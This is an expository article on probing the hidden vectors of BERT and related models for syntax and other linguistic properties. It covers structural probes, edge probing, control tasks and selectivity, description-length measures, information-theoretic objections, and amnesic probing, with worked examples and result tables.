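Hewitt and Manning tested whether the hidden vectors of BERT and ELMo, an earlier recurrent model, encode whole parse trees. Unlike a part-of-speech tag, which belongs to a single word, a parse tree connects all the words in a sentence.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* defines the tree distance between two words as the number of links on the path between them in the sentence's syntax tree. In its example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is right next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away from "was". The tree can be reconstructed from all the distances, because two words are linked exactly when their distance is 1.

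Hidden vectors also have distances between them, but these reflect everything the vectors encode, not just grammar. The probe therefore learns a matrix B that picks out the relevant part. For words with hidden vectors hᵢ and hⱼ, it computes the squared distance

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

The probe computes the squared distance between two words by subtracting one word's vector from the other's, multiplying the result by a matrix B, squaring each entry and adding up the squares. Training adjusts a single B to bring these squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances for all pairs of words within each training sentence. It divides each sentence's total error by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences don't dominate.

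In the phrase "the hairy dog", "the" and "hairy" both depend on "dog". In an invented example, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 5) for "the", (0, 1, −2) for "hairy" and (0, 0, 3) for "dog", and B drops the third number.

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance between hidden vectors | Squared distance after applying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, dog | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| hairy, dog | 1 | 26 | 1 |
| the, hairy | 2 | 51 | 2 |

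Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than plain ones. In the example, the plain distance between "the" and "hairy" after applying B would be √2, or about 1.41, instead of 2.

To recover the tree for a new sentence, they compute the squared distance between every pair of words and build the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Here it links "the" and "hairy" to "dog". The main score, the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), is the percentage of correct links, ignoring direction and punctuation. A second probe supplies the direction by learning a matrix that makes the squared length of each word's vector match the word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

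They trained and tested the probes on parsed *Wall Street Journal* sentences.

| Vectors or rule | Correct links (UUAS) | Correct root |
|---|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| The same, averaged over the sentence with nearby words counting most | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| The same, passed through an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 64.4 |
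| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-Base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-Large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The untrained layer more than doubled the score of the word vectors alone, which shows why such a baseline is necessary. It is the right baseline for ELMo, whose training added 17 points. It is only a rough one for BERT, since an untrained BERT might score differently, but a lead of 20 points is still good evidence that BERT's vectors encode much of the tree. The relevant part of the vectors is also small, since reducing B's output from 768 or 1,024 numbers to 64 or 128 did not lower accuracy.

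However, the score does not measure how much grammar the vectors contain. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* compared the structural probe with a more conventional parser that had the same small set of parameters. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it was 11.1 points higher. Hewitt and Manning had expected a neural parser to do better because their probe tests a strict hypothesis about distances between all pairs of words. A high score on a syntax probe also does not mean that a model handles grammar well. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained several kinds of syntax probe on a range of models and found that the results did not explain how the models performed on BLiMP, the test that pairs grammatical with ungrammatical sentences.

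### Edge probing and the pipeline

Older language software often worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues examined whether BERT's layers follow a similar order.

Edge probing turns linguistic tasks into labelling one or two stretches of text, known as spans. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", one probe receives the vector for "Toronto" and has to classify the type of entity. Another receives the vectors for "smoked" and "Toronto" and has to label Toronto as the one being beaten. The probe has no access to vectors outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the encoder.

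To summarise where BERT encodes the information for a task, Tenney and colleagues used two measures. For the first, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers, counting the starting vectors as layer 0, and learns the weights during training. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ,

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the second, they trained a series of probes. The first had access only to layer 0, the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on. If Δ(ℓ) is the rise in F1 when layer ℓ becomes available,

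expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), counting from layer 1

Suppose a model has three layers and the probe learns weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for layers 0 to 3. The centre of gravity is 0 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 2.0. Suppose also that F1 rises from 80 to 88, 92 and 94 as the probe gains access to layers 1, 2 and 3. The expected layer uses only the improvements of 8, 4 and 2, and excludes the 80 points that need no context. It is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) / 14, or about 1.6.

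By both measures, part-of-speech tagging came earliest in BERT-Large, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). BERT-Base showed the same general order. Grammatical information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning tended to be spread across the network.

The two measures gave different locations, though. Most of the improvement in F1 came in layers 1 to 7 of 24, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggested that shallow clues are enough for probes to get many examples right in early layers, while harder examples need later layers.

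The pipeline order is also an average over many sentences, and individual sentences can depart from it. For "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on BERT-Base first labelled Toronto as a place. They switched to "organisation", the correct label for a sports team, only after identifying Toronto as the target of "smoked".

### How far the pipeline picture holds

The expected layer depends on the examples as well as the model. If a data set contained more ambiguous names like "Toronto", the expected layer for recognising entities would probably rise, even though BERT had not changed. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) found that probing results also depend on the linguistic theory used to define the task's labels. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) found that the layers that encode linguistic knowledge differ among models related to BERT.

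Aoyama and Schneider (2022) broadly confirmed the general order without training a probe. In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, they examined which words BERT would predict for a masked position at each layer. They also found that the layers that encode grammar and meaning differ between classes of words, which a single average per task hides.

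Some properties of a sentence become harder to decode in BERT's later layers, while others remain decodable in every layer. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained a probe to predict the number of words in a sentence from the average of its hidden vectors. The probe was exactly right for 91% of sentences in the first layer and 44% in the last. Probes for the tense of the main verb and for whether its object was singular or plural stayed above 82% accuracy in every layer.

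Mohebbi and colleagues also used gradients to find which tokens the probes relied on. In the higher layers, most of the remaining information about length was in SEP and full stops, the same tokens that many heads seem to attend to when their usual function doesn't apply. For tense and number, the "s" that the tokenizer splits off from some words was one important token. It starts with the same vector in "reads" and "books", but in later layers its vectors form separate groups for verbs and plural nouns.

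*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* reports the result that fits a strict pipeline least well. It used linear probes to distinguish four sentence patterns that differ in how the verb combines with its subject and objects. Accuracy was at chance (about 25%) in layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 on. If this holds up, BERT encodes a fairly abstract property of the sentence by layer 2. However, the probe on the verb's own vector was also near chance in layer 1, which is odd because a verb such as "give" is already a strong clue to the pattern.

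The evidence supports a rough tendency for earlier layers to encode form and later layers to encode meaning, without sharp boundaries between them. Many researchers nevertheless treat the layers as having fixed roles. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (2026) assigns surface features to layers 1 to 5, grammar and local meaning to layers 6 to 9, and abstract meaning to layers 10 to 12, and studies layer 8 for that reason. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) is more cautious and treats the link between early layers and grammar as a hypothesis to test.

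### Probing the steps of answering a question

Tenney and colleagues probed only pretrained models. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019), in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?*, fine-tuned BERT on three question-answering data sets and looked for the steps of the task in its layers. One question from the artificial data set bAbI is "What is Emily afraid of?" The passage includes the facts that Emily is a wolf and wolves are afraid of cats, along with irrelevant facts about sheep and mice.

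"How Does BERT Answer Questions?" trained probes on every layer for entity type, coreference, the relation between two entities, question type, and whether a sentence contained a fact needed for the answer. It also probed BERT without fine-tuning to identify what fine-tuning had added.

Probes could decode entity types in earlier layers than the other information. Coreference and relations peaked in later layers, and the facts needed to answer the question were easiest to identify near the last layer. Fine-tuning barely affected the probes for entities, coreference and relations, except that some of this information disappeared from the last layers. Fine-tuning on SQuAD, which has questions about Wikipedia articles, made question type easier to decode from layer 5 on, but fine-tuning on bAbI made it harder, probably because bAbI's sentence patterns are so rigid that the model can find the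 answer without knowing the question type.

Van Aken and colleagues also plotted the vectors of individual examples in two dimensions. Early layers grouped words by topic. In the middle layers, "Emily" was close to "wolf", and in later layers the question was close to the fact about wolves and cats. In the last layer, "cats" was separate from the other words. The researchers compare these phases to human reasoning, but this comparison goes beyond the evidence. The probes and plots show that different information becomes prominent at different depths, but they don't show that BERT first finds the needed facts and then uses them to choose an answer.

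Their third data set, HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several places. In the first five layers, the probe for needed facts had a decent score only because it always predicted the most common class. It never became very accurate in later layers either, and van Aken and colleagues took this as the reason BERT did poorly on these questions. Consistent with their explanation, BERT scored 56.8 when the input included distracting sentences and 80.4 when it contained only the needed ones, although the shorter input may also have helped.

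### ModernBERT and other recent models

Probing remains common, and linear probes are still a standard choice. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026) trains a linear probe on each layer of four BERT-style models to study an Italian construction that repeats a noun around a preposition, as its title does.

The clearest results for ModernBERT come from Zhang and McCoy, whose probes recovered the subject, verb and object with high accuracy from the vectors of every model they tried. Guessing the subject or object at random from the 77 possibilities would be right about 1.3% of the time.

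Zhang and McCoy also suggest why linear probes succeed. They fitted a formula that treats each sentence vector as a sum of parts, one for each combination of a word and its role, such as "actor" as subject. The formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors from ModernBERT and two other embedding models. They used it to calculate weights for linear probes, which performed about as well as trained ones. But all their sentences followed the pattern "the actor will see the chef", so the subject was always the second word. The probes may have identified words by position instead of grammatical role.

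Li and Subramani probed 25 models, including BERT and several recent text-generating models but not ModernBERT, using ordinary text in six languages. They tested whether probes could identify a word's inflection (such as past tense) and its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). In English, linear probes identified the inflection about 90% to 100% of the time in every layer. Accuracy for the dictionary form started high and fell with depth, most steeply in encoders. Li and Subramani warn that there are far more dictionary forms than inflections, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the difference. The high accuracy in early layers is also doubtful, because the probes did almost as well on a control task with random labels.

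In the middle layers, probes predicted a word's dictionary form with about 60% to 90% accuracy from hidden vectors, but only 20% to 40% from the output of the attention heads alone. This gap would be expected if attention mainly brings in information from other words, while the residual connection preserves information about the word itself.

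## Why high probe accuracy can mislead

A probe that tags 97% of words correctly may have found parts of speech encoded in BERT's vectors, or it may have learned the tagging itself and used the vectors only to identify each word. If it has merely memorised that "dog" is a noun and "the" a determiner, its accuracy reflects the training labels more than anything BERT learned about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input.

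### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's solution is to train the same kind of probe on a second task, the control task, which it can solve only by memorising. Each distinct word, or word type, gets one random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, the random labels are ordinary tags, drawn in proportion to how common they are. "Walks" might be labelled "adverb" in every sentence, whether it is a verb or a noun. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. It can only guess the labels of words that were not in the training data.

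Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random tags. Suppose probe A correctly predicts 95% of the real tags and 60% of the random ones, while probe B correctly predicts 97% and 94%. B is more accurate, but its selectivity is 3 points, while A's is 35. Since B can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, its 97% is weak evidence about the vectors. A is much worse at memorising but scores only two points lower than B on the real tags, so the vectors probably make those tags easy to predict.

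Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed the first layer of the recurrent model ELMo, using *Wall Street Journal* sentences and a set of 45 tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

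A hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by more than 20 on the random ones. Most of the extra capacity is unnecessary, because a hidden layer of 10 units does almost as well on the real task. The most popular way to restrain a probe was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It did not help the probe with one large hidden layer, whose selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1.

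The less selective probes also often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", although the corpus treats it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes formed the category themselves by combining two separate clues, the final "s" and the fact that the word is part of a name. Linear probes made this mistake much less often, though they were worse at telling adjectives from nouns.

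Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which earlier researchers had read as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so the probe may have gained its small advantage there by recognising words.

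### What random labels leave open

The case for selectivity is weaker on harder tasks. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version, each word type was randomly assigned to always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer found 92.3% of the real links but 93.0% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler probe had a selectivity of 6.6 but found only 89.0% of the real links. Hewitt and Liang accepted that researchers might choose the less selective probe here, because the simpler one seems to miss some syntactic information.

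In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected to the control task. The task removes all ambiguity, so it doesn't resemble language, and its best solution is a lookup table that learns no parameters. Suppose 5% of the test words are new and the most common label covers 15% of words. A table that repeats the labels from training and guesses the most common one for new words is right 1 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 95.75% of the time. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise memorising, since people also have to memorise words to learn a language.

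Another objection is that accuracy on random labels does not come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. It predicted 74.48% of the random labels correctly, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own figures show that accuracy on random labels also depends on the vectors the probe is given. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the same linear probe 71.2% on random labels in ELMo's first layer, 65.2% in the second, and 75.7% in an untrained layer. Accuracy varies because the random label depends on the word, and some vectors make the word easier to identify than others.

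A control task also depends on the researcher correctly guessing what the probe might exploit. For part-of-speech tagging, the obvious shortcut is the word type. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden vectors from a language model's written reasoning would succeed when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The study's control task therefore gave every vector at the same position the same random label. A second control shuffled the real labels within each position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

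The dog advertisements would need a different control. If the same owners post many advertisements, a probe might learn to associate each owner's style with how often visitors write to that owner. Researchers could detect this by assigning one random label to each owner, but not by assigning random labels to words.

### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach a given accuracy. Earlier researchers had exposed weak probing results by shrinking the probe or its training set until real and random labels gave different scores. Voita and Titov wanted a measure that did not depend on such tuning.

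They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden vectors, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for it, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob needs the same probe to decode it, and sending the probe's weights would also take bits.

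The online code avoids sending the weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the type of probe, its random starting values and its training procedure, and then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without using a probe. With K possible labels, each one costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train a probe on that block. Because they follow the same procedure, they get identical probes.
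3. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block, and Bob uses them to decode it.
4. Both train a new probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has all the labels.

The total number of bits is the description length. Voita and Titov ended their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 100% of the data, roughly doubling each time.

Suppose we have 800 labels of four kinds. Without a probe, encoding each label takes 2 bits, so encoding all 800 takes 1,600 bits. Suppose also that a probe trained on all 800 labels would reach the same accuracy on vectors A and B, but would learn faster from A.

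| Labels sent | Labels used for training | A: bits per label | A: bits | B: bits per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 2 | 200 | 2 | 200 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Total | | | 500 | | 820 |

Accuracy would not distinguish A from B, but the description length is 64% greater for B.

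Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two large hidden layers. Encoding the labels without a probe would have taken about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
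| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. This is probably because a few regularities cover most real tags, including those of new words, while the probe has to learn each random tag separately. Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags eight times, but description length was shorter for the real tags every time. Description length also varied less between training runs, whereas layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed and less accurate with another.

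A second code, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. It removes unnecessary units during training. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, the probe for real tags at layer 1 kept 55 and 35 units, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar description lengths, which suggests that the same regularity allows a probe to learn from few examples and to be small.

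Description length still depends on the type of probe and how it learns, and it grows with the number of labels, so it is mainly useful for comparisons on the same data. Researchers continue to use it, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

### The information was already in the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues had a more fundamental doubt. Probing papers often claim to measure how much information the vectors contain about a property. In information theory, this quantity is the mutual information between the property T and the vector R:

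I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe gives an upper limit, because its average loss in bits per label can't be lower than H(T | R). The best probe gives the tightest limit, so researchers who want to measure information should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and vectors that encode the property.

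The next step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data can't add information about anything else. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence and nothing else, so the vectors can't contain more information about syntax than the sentence does. They probably don't contain less, either. There are infinitely many possible vectors for every possible sentence, so two different sentences should practically never produce exactly the same vector. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the vectors, along with everything the sentence reveals about its syntax. Hence

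I(T; sentence) = I(T; BERT's vectors)

If this is right, a perfect probe would measure how well a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words, which is a property of English rather than of BERT.

The assumption that every vector is unique seems reasonable, and *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) defends a similar claim. But *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that many of a transformer's operations are not reversible for arbitrary inputs, so the model is invertible only for a restricted set of possible inputs.

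Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much multilingual BERT adds to fastText, a simple baseline that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A fastText vector reduced it to 0.39 bits and a BERT vector to 0.23, so context removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT reduced uncertainty more than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For the type of grammatical link between two words, it did so in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12.2%, in English.

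In the other six languages, BERT's vectors appeared to contain less information about parts of speech than fastText's. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain all the information in a fixed word vector. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the result to the probes, which had too little training data to extract all of that information. Even their estimates therefore measured what a probe could learn from limited data.

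### Replies based on ease of extraction

BERT can rearrange the information in a sentence so that a simple classifier, or BERT's own later layers, can use it, even if it adds none. A sentence already contains all the information about its grammar, but a linear classifier can't extract it from a string of letters, just as a reader can't understand an encrypted message without the key. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this interpretation and recommended that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is large enough. Description length is one attempt at a definition.

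The information-theoretic argument also applies to an untrained BERT, as long as its vectors are unique, so by that standard a trained network and a random one contain equal information about grammar. In practice, Voita and Titov found a clear difference when they compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On a larger part-of-speech data set, encoding the tags using the first layer's vectors took 192 kilobits with the trained model and 294 with the random one, although accuracy differed by only about two points (97.8% and 95.7%). The argument is therefore best taken as a reason to stop describing probes as measures of total information, but it gives little reason to stop using them.

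Two papers from 2021 put this reply into mathematical terms. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data-processing inequality fails for an observer with limited knowledge. Suppose a label depends on how far a number is above the average, but the observer doesn't know the average. Subtracting the average from every number adds no information in the usual sense, but it makes the label easier for this observer to predict. Processing data can similarly make a label easier to predict for a probe with limited training data.

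*Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much information that a chosen type of probe can use is added by the hidden vectors to a baseline, such as the word vector without context. One probe receives the baseline, with zeros in place of the hidden vector, and a second receives both vectors. The second does better only if the hidden vector provides something the baseline does not. This addresses the worry about memorised words more directly than random labels do, since both probes can memorise.

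*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both linear and multilayer probes because there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be. Barez and colleagues prefer simple probes and advise caution when only a multilayer probe succeeds. They cite a 2025 finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm. Their advice seems right for finding out what BERT has made easy to extract, but the strongest available probe is the better choice when the only question is whether the vectors could reveal a patient's diagnosis.

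### One neuron, several meanings

These corrections all concern the probe, but the data set can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at individual neurons, which they defined as single entries in the 768-number CLS vector from the last layer. For each neuron, they listed the ten sentences in a data set that gave it the highest values and looked for something the sentences had in common.

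The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between data sets, although the model was the same each time and had not been fine-tuned. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Anyone who had used only one of these data sets would have had a clear but probably wrong idea of what the neuron represents.

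To see how common this was, two annotators examined each list without knowing whether it contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern for 80% of the 25 neurons, compared with 14% of the random lists. Across four data sets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns. Random directions, which combine all 768 numbers with arbitrary weights, showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of cases. This matters for probing because a linear probe's weights for a label also define a direction. Finding a pattern along that direction in one collection of texts does not show that the direction has the same meaning in others.

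Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the data. Each data set occupies its own region of the vector space, and a simple classifier could usually identify which data set a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they found, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per list.

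Some directions did have a consistent relation to words. The researchers divided each data set into five groups by a neuron's value and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from group to group. In any single data set, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four data sets, though this is still far more than expected by chance.

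Devlin and colleagues had warned that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning, so the illusion might be weaker for the vectors of individual words, which most probing studies use. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test word vectors, but their advice to check an interpretation on several data sets applies to those too.

### Predicting the vectors from the properties

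Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the vectors from a set of known properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They then remove one group of properties, fit the regression again and measure how much the unexplained variance increases. Unexplained variance is the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to predict.

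The accuracy of ordinary probes doesn't show which property shapes a model's vectors more, because the tasks have different labels and differ in difficulty. In wav2vec2, a transformer for speech, Shen and colleagues' probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but that doesn't mean the speaker shapes the vectors more. Properties can instead be compared by how much of the variance in the vectors each one uniquely explains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that words and syntax together leave 60% of that variance unexplained, and that the figure rises to 63% without syntax and 70% without words. Syntax then uniquely explains 3% of the variance, and words 10%.

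A property can be easy to decode and still explain very little of the variance in a model's vectors. Suppose the 768 numbers in a vector vary independently and by the same amount, and one of them is always positive for one speaker and negative for another. A probe could tell the speakers apart perfectly, but the speaker's identity could explain at most 1/768 of the variance, or 0.13%.

Shen and colleagues found a real example of this in a version of wav2vec2 that they had fine-tuned to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its top layers well above the baseline. Yet removing the information about speech sounds from the encoding probe made almost no difference, while removing the speaker's identity left nearly all the variance unexplained. After fine-tuning, the variation in these layers almost entirely reflected who was speaking, which the ordinary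 probe for speech sounds could not show.

For BERT, Shen and colleagues used the text of audiobooks. They represented words by fastText vectors, and syntax by part of speech, type of grammatical link, depth in the parse tree, the word's position and the sentence's length. Removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance, and removing the word vectors increased it more. RoBERTa and ModernBERT gave similar results. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain.

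That conclusion may be too strong. Position and sentence length are not syntax in the usual sense, and BERT adds a position vector to every token at the start, so part of the contribution may come from word order alone. The fastText vectors also represent the words imperfectly. A linear classifier could predict only 62.8% of parts of speech from them, while Tenney and colleagues' probes reached 89% with BERT's own starting vectors. Some of what looks like syntax could therefore be information about the word that is missing from the fastText vectors.

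The measured contribution of a group of properties also depends on how many numbers represent it. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors from 100 numbers to 25, the words' measured contribution to wav2vec2's vectors fell to about 57% of its original value. They therefore trust comparisons of one property across models more than rankings of different properties within a model. A property with a small contribution may still be important to the model, since a later layer could depend on the one number in 768 that identifies the speaker.

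## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even an accurate and selective probe can decode a property that the model does not use. Researchers can test whether the model uses the property by controlling what the model needs to learn, or by editing its hidden vectors and checking whether its output changes.

### Decodable but not needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to label sentence pairs from the MultiNLI dataset by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help these models choose a label. They trained others on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences, half past and half present, from each model's sentence vectors. The researchers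 repeated the experiment with the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

The table gives the results for a recurrent model that averages its hidden vectors. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Training pairs | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 69,652 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 102,452 | 79.5 | 78.8 |
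| Number of the object | 43,178 | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the property could have helped the model. They can't have memorised which words go with which label, because the relevant words in the test sentences did not appear in the probes' training data.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on a large collection of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on all of MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors, holding tense constant made little difference (63.1%, compared with 63.8% for mixed tenses).

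They also built an artificial task in which the model had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately when the model's hidden vectors were smaller. A model may keep information it doesn't need if its vectors have room for it.

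These experiments show that you can't tell from a probe's accuracy whether a model needed a property. They don't prove that models trained on mixed tenses ignore tense. The experiments used recurrent networks and sums of word vectors, not BERT, but the same problem is at least as likely with BERT because it starts with far more pretrained information than a set of word vectors.

### Amnesic probing

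Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove a property from BERT's hidden vectors and measure how well the model still predicts words. Another option is to train a copy of the model to forget the property, as the method CausaLM does, but they wanted to study the original model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. For a property with two labels, the probe's weights form a single direction, w.
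2. Remove the part of each hidden vector h that lies along w, replacing h by h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors and remove its direction too. Repeat until a linear probe is at most one percentage point better than the common-class baseline.
4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure its accuracy. Compare this with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

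The first three steps are called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If a property has more than two labels, each round removes one direction per label.

In an invented example of one round, each vector has two numbers and the probe's direction is w = (1, 1), so ‖w‖² = 2. A positive score means "noun".

| Word | h | h·w | Part along w | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (noun) | (3, 1) | 4 | (2, 2) | (1, −1) |
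| cat (noun) | (4, 0) | 4 | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| walk (verb) | (−1, −3) | −4 | (−2, −2) | (1, −1) |

The probe now gives every word a score of 0, so it can't distinguish nouns from verbs. "Dog" and "cat" still have different vectors, but "dog" and "walk" now have identical vectors because they differed only along w. A model that relied on that difference would confuse them.

### Which properties mattered

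Elazar and colleagues tested six properties in the last layer of BERT-Base. In the main experiment, the input included the word the model had to predict, so the model was right 94% of the time before they removed any of the properties.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Common-class baseline | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
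| Type of grammatical link | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The model's predictions depended on parts of speech and named entities but not on phrase boundaries, even though probes could decode phrase boundaries far better than the baseline. The result for grammatical links is hard to interpret because the test removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many ruins the model whichever directions are chosen.

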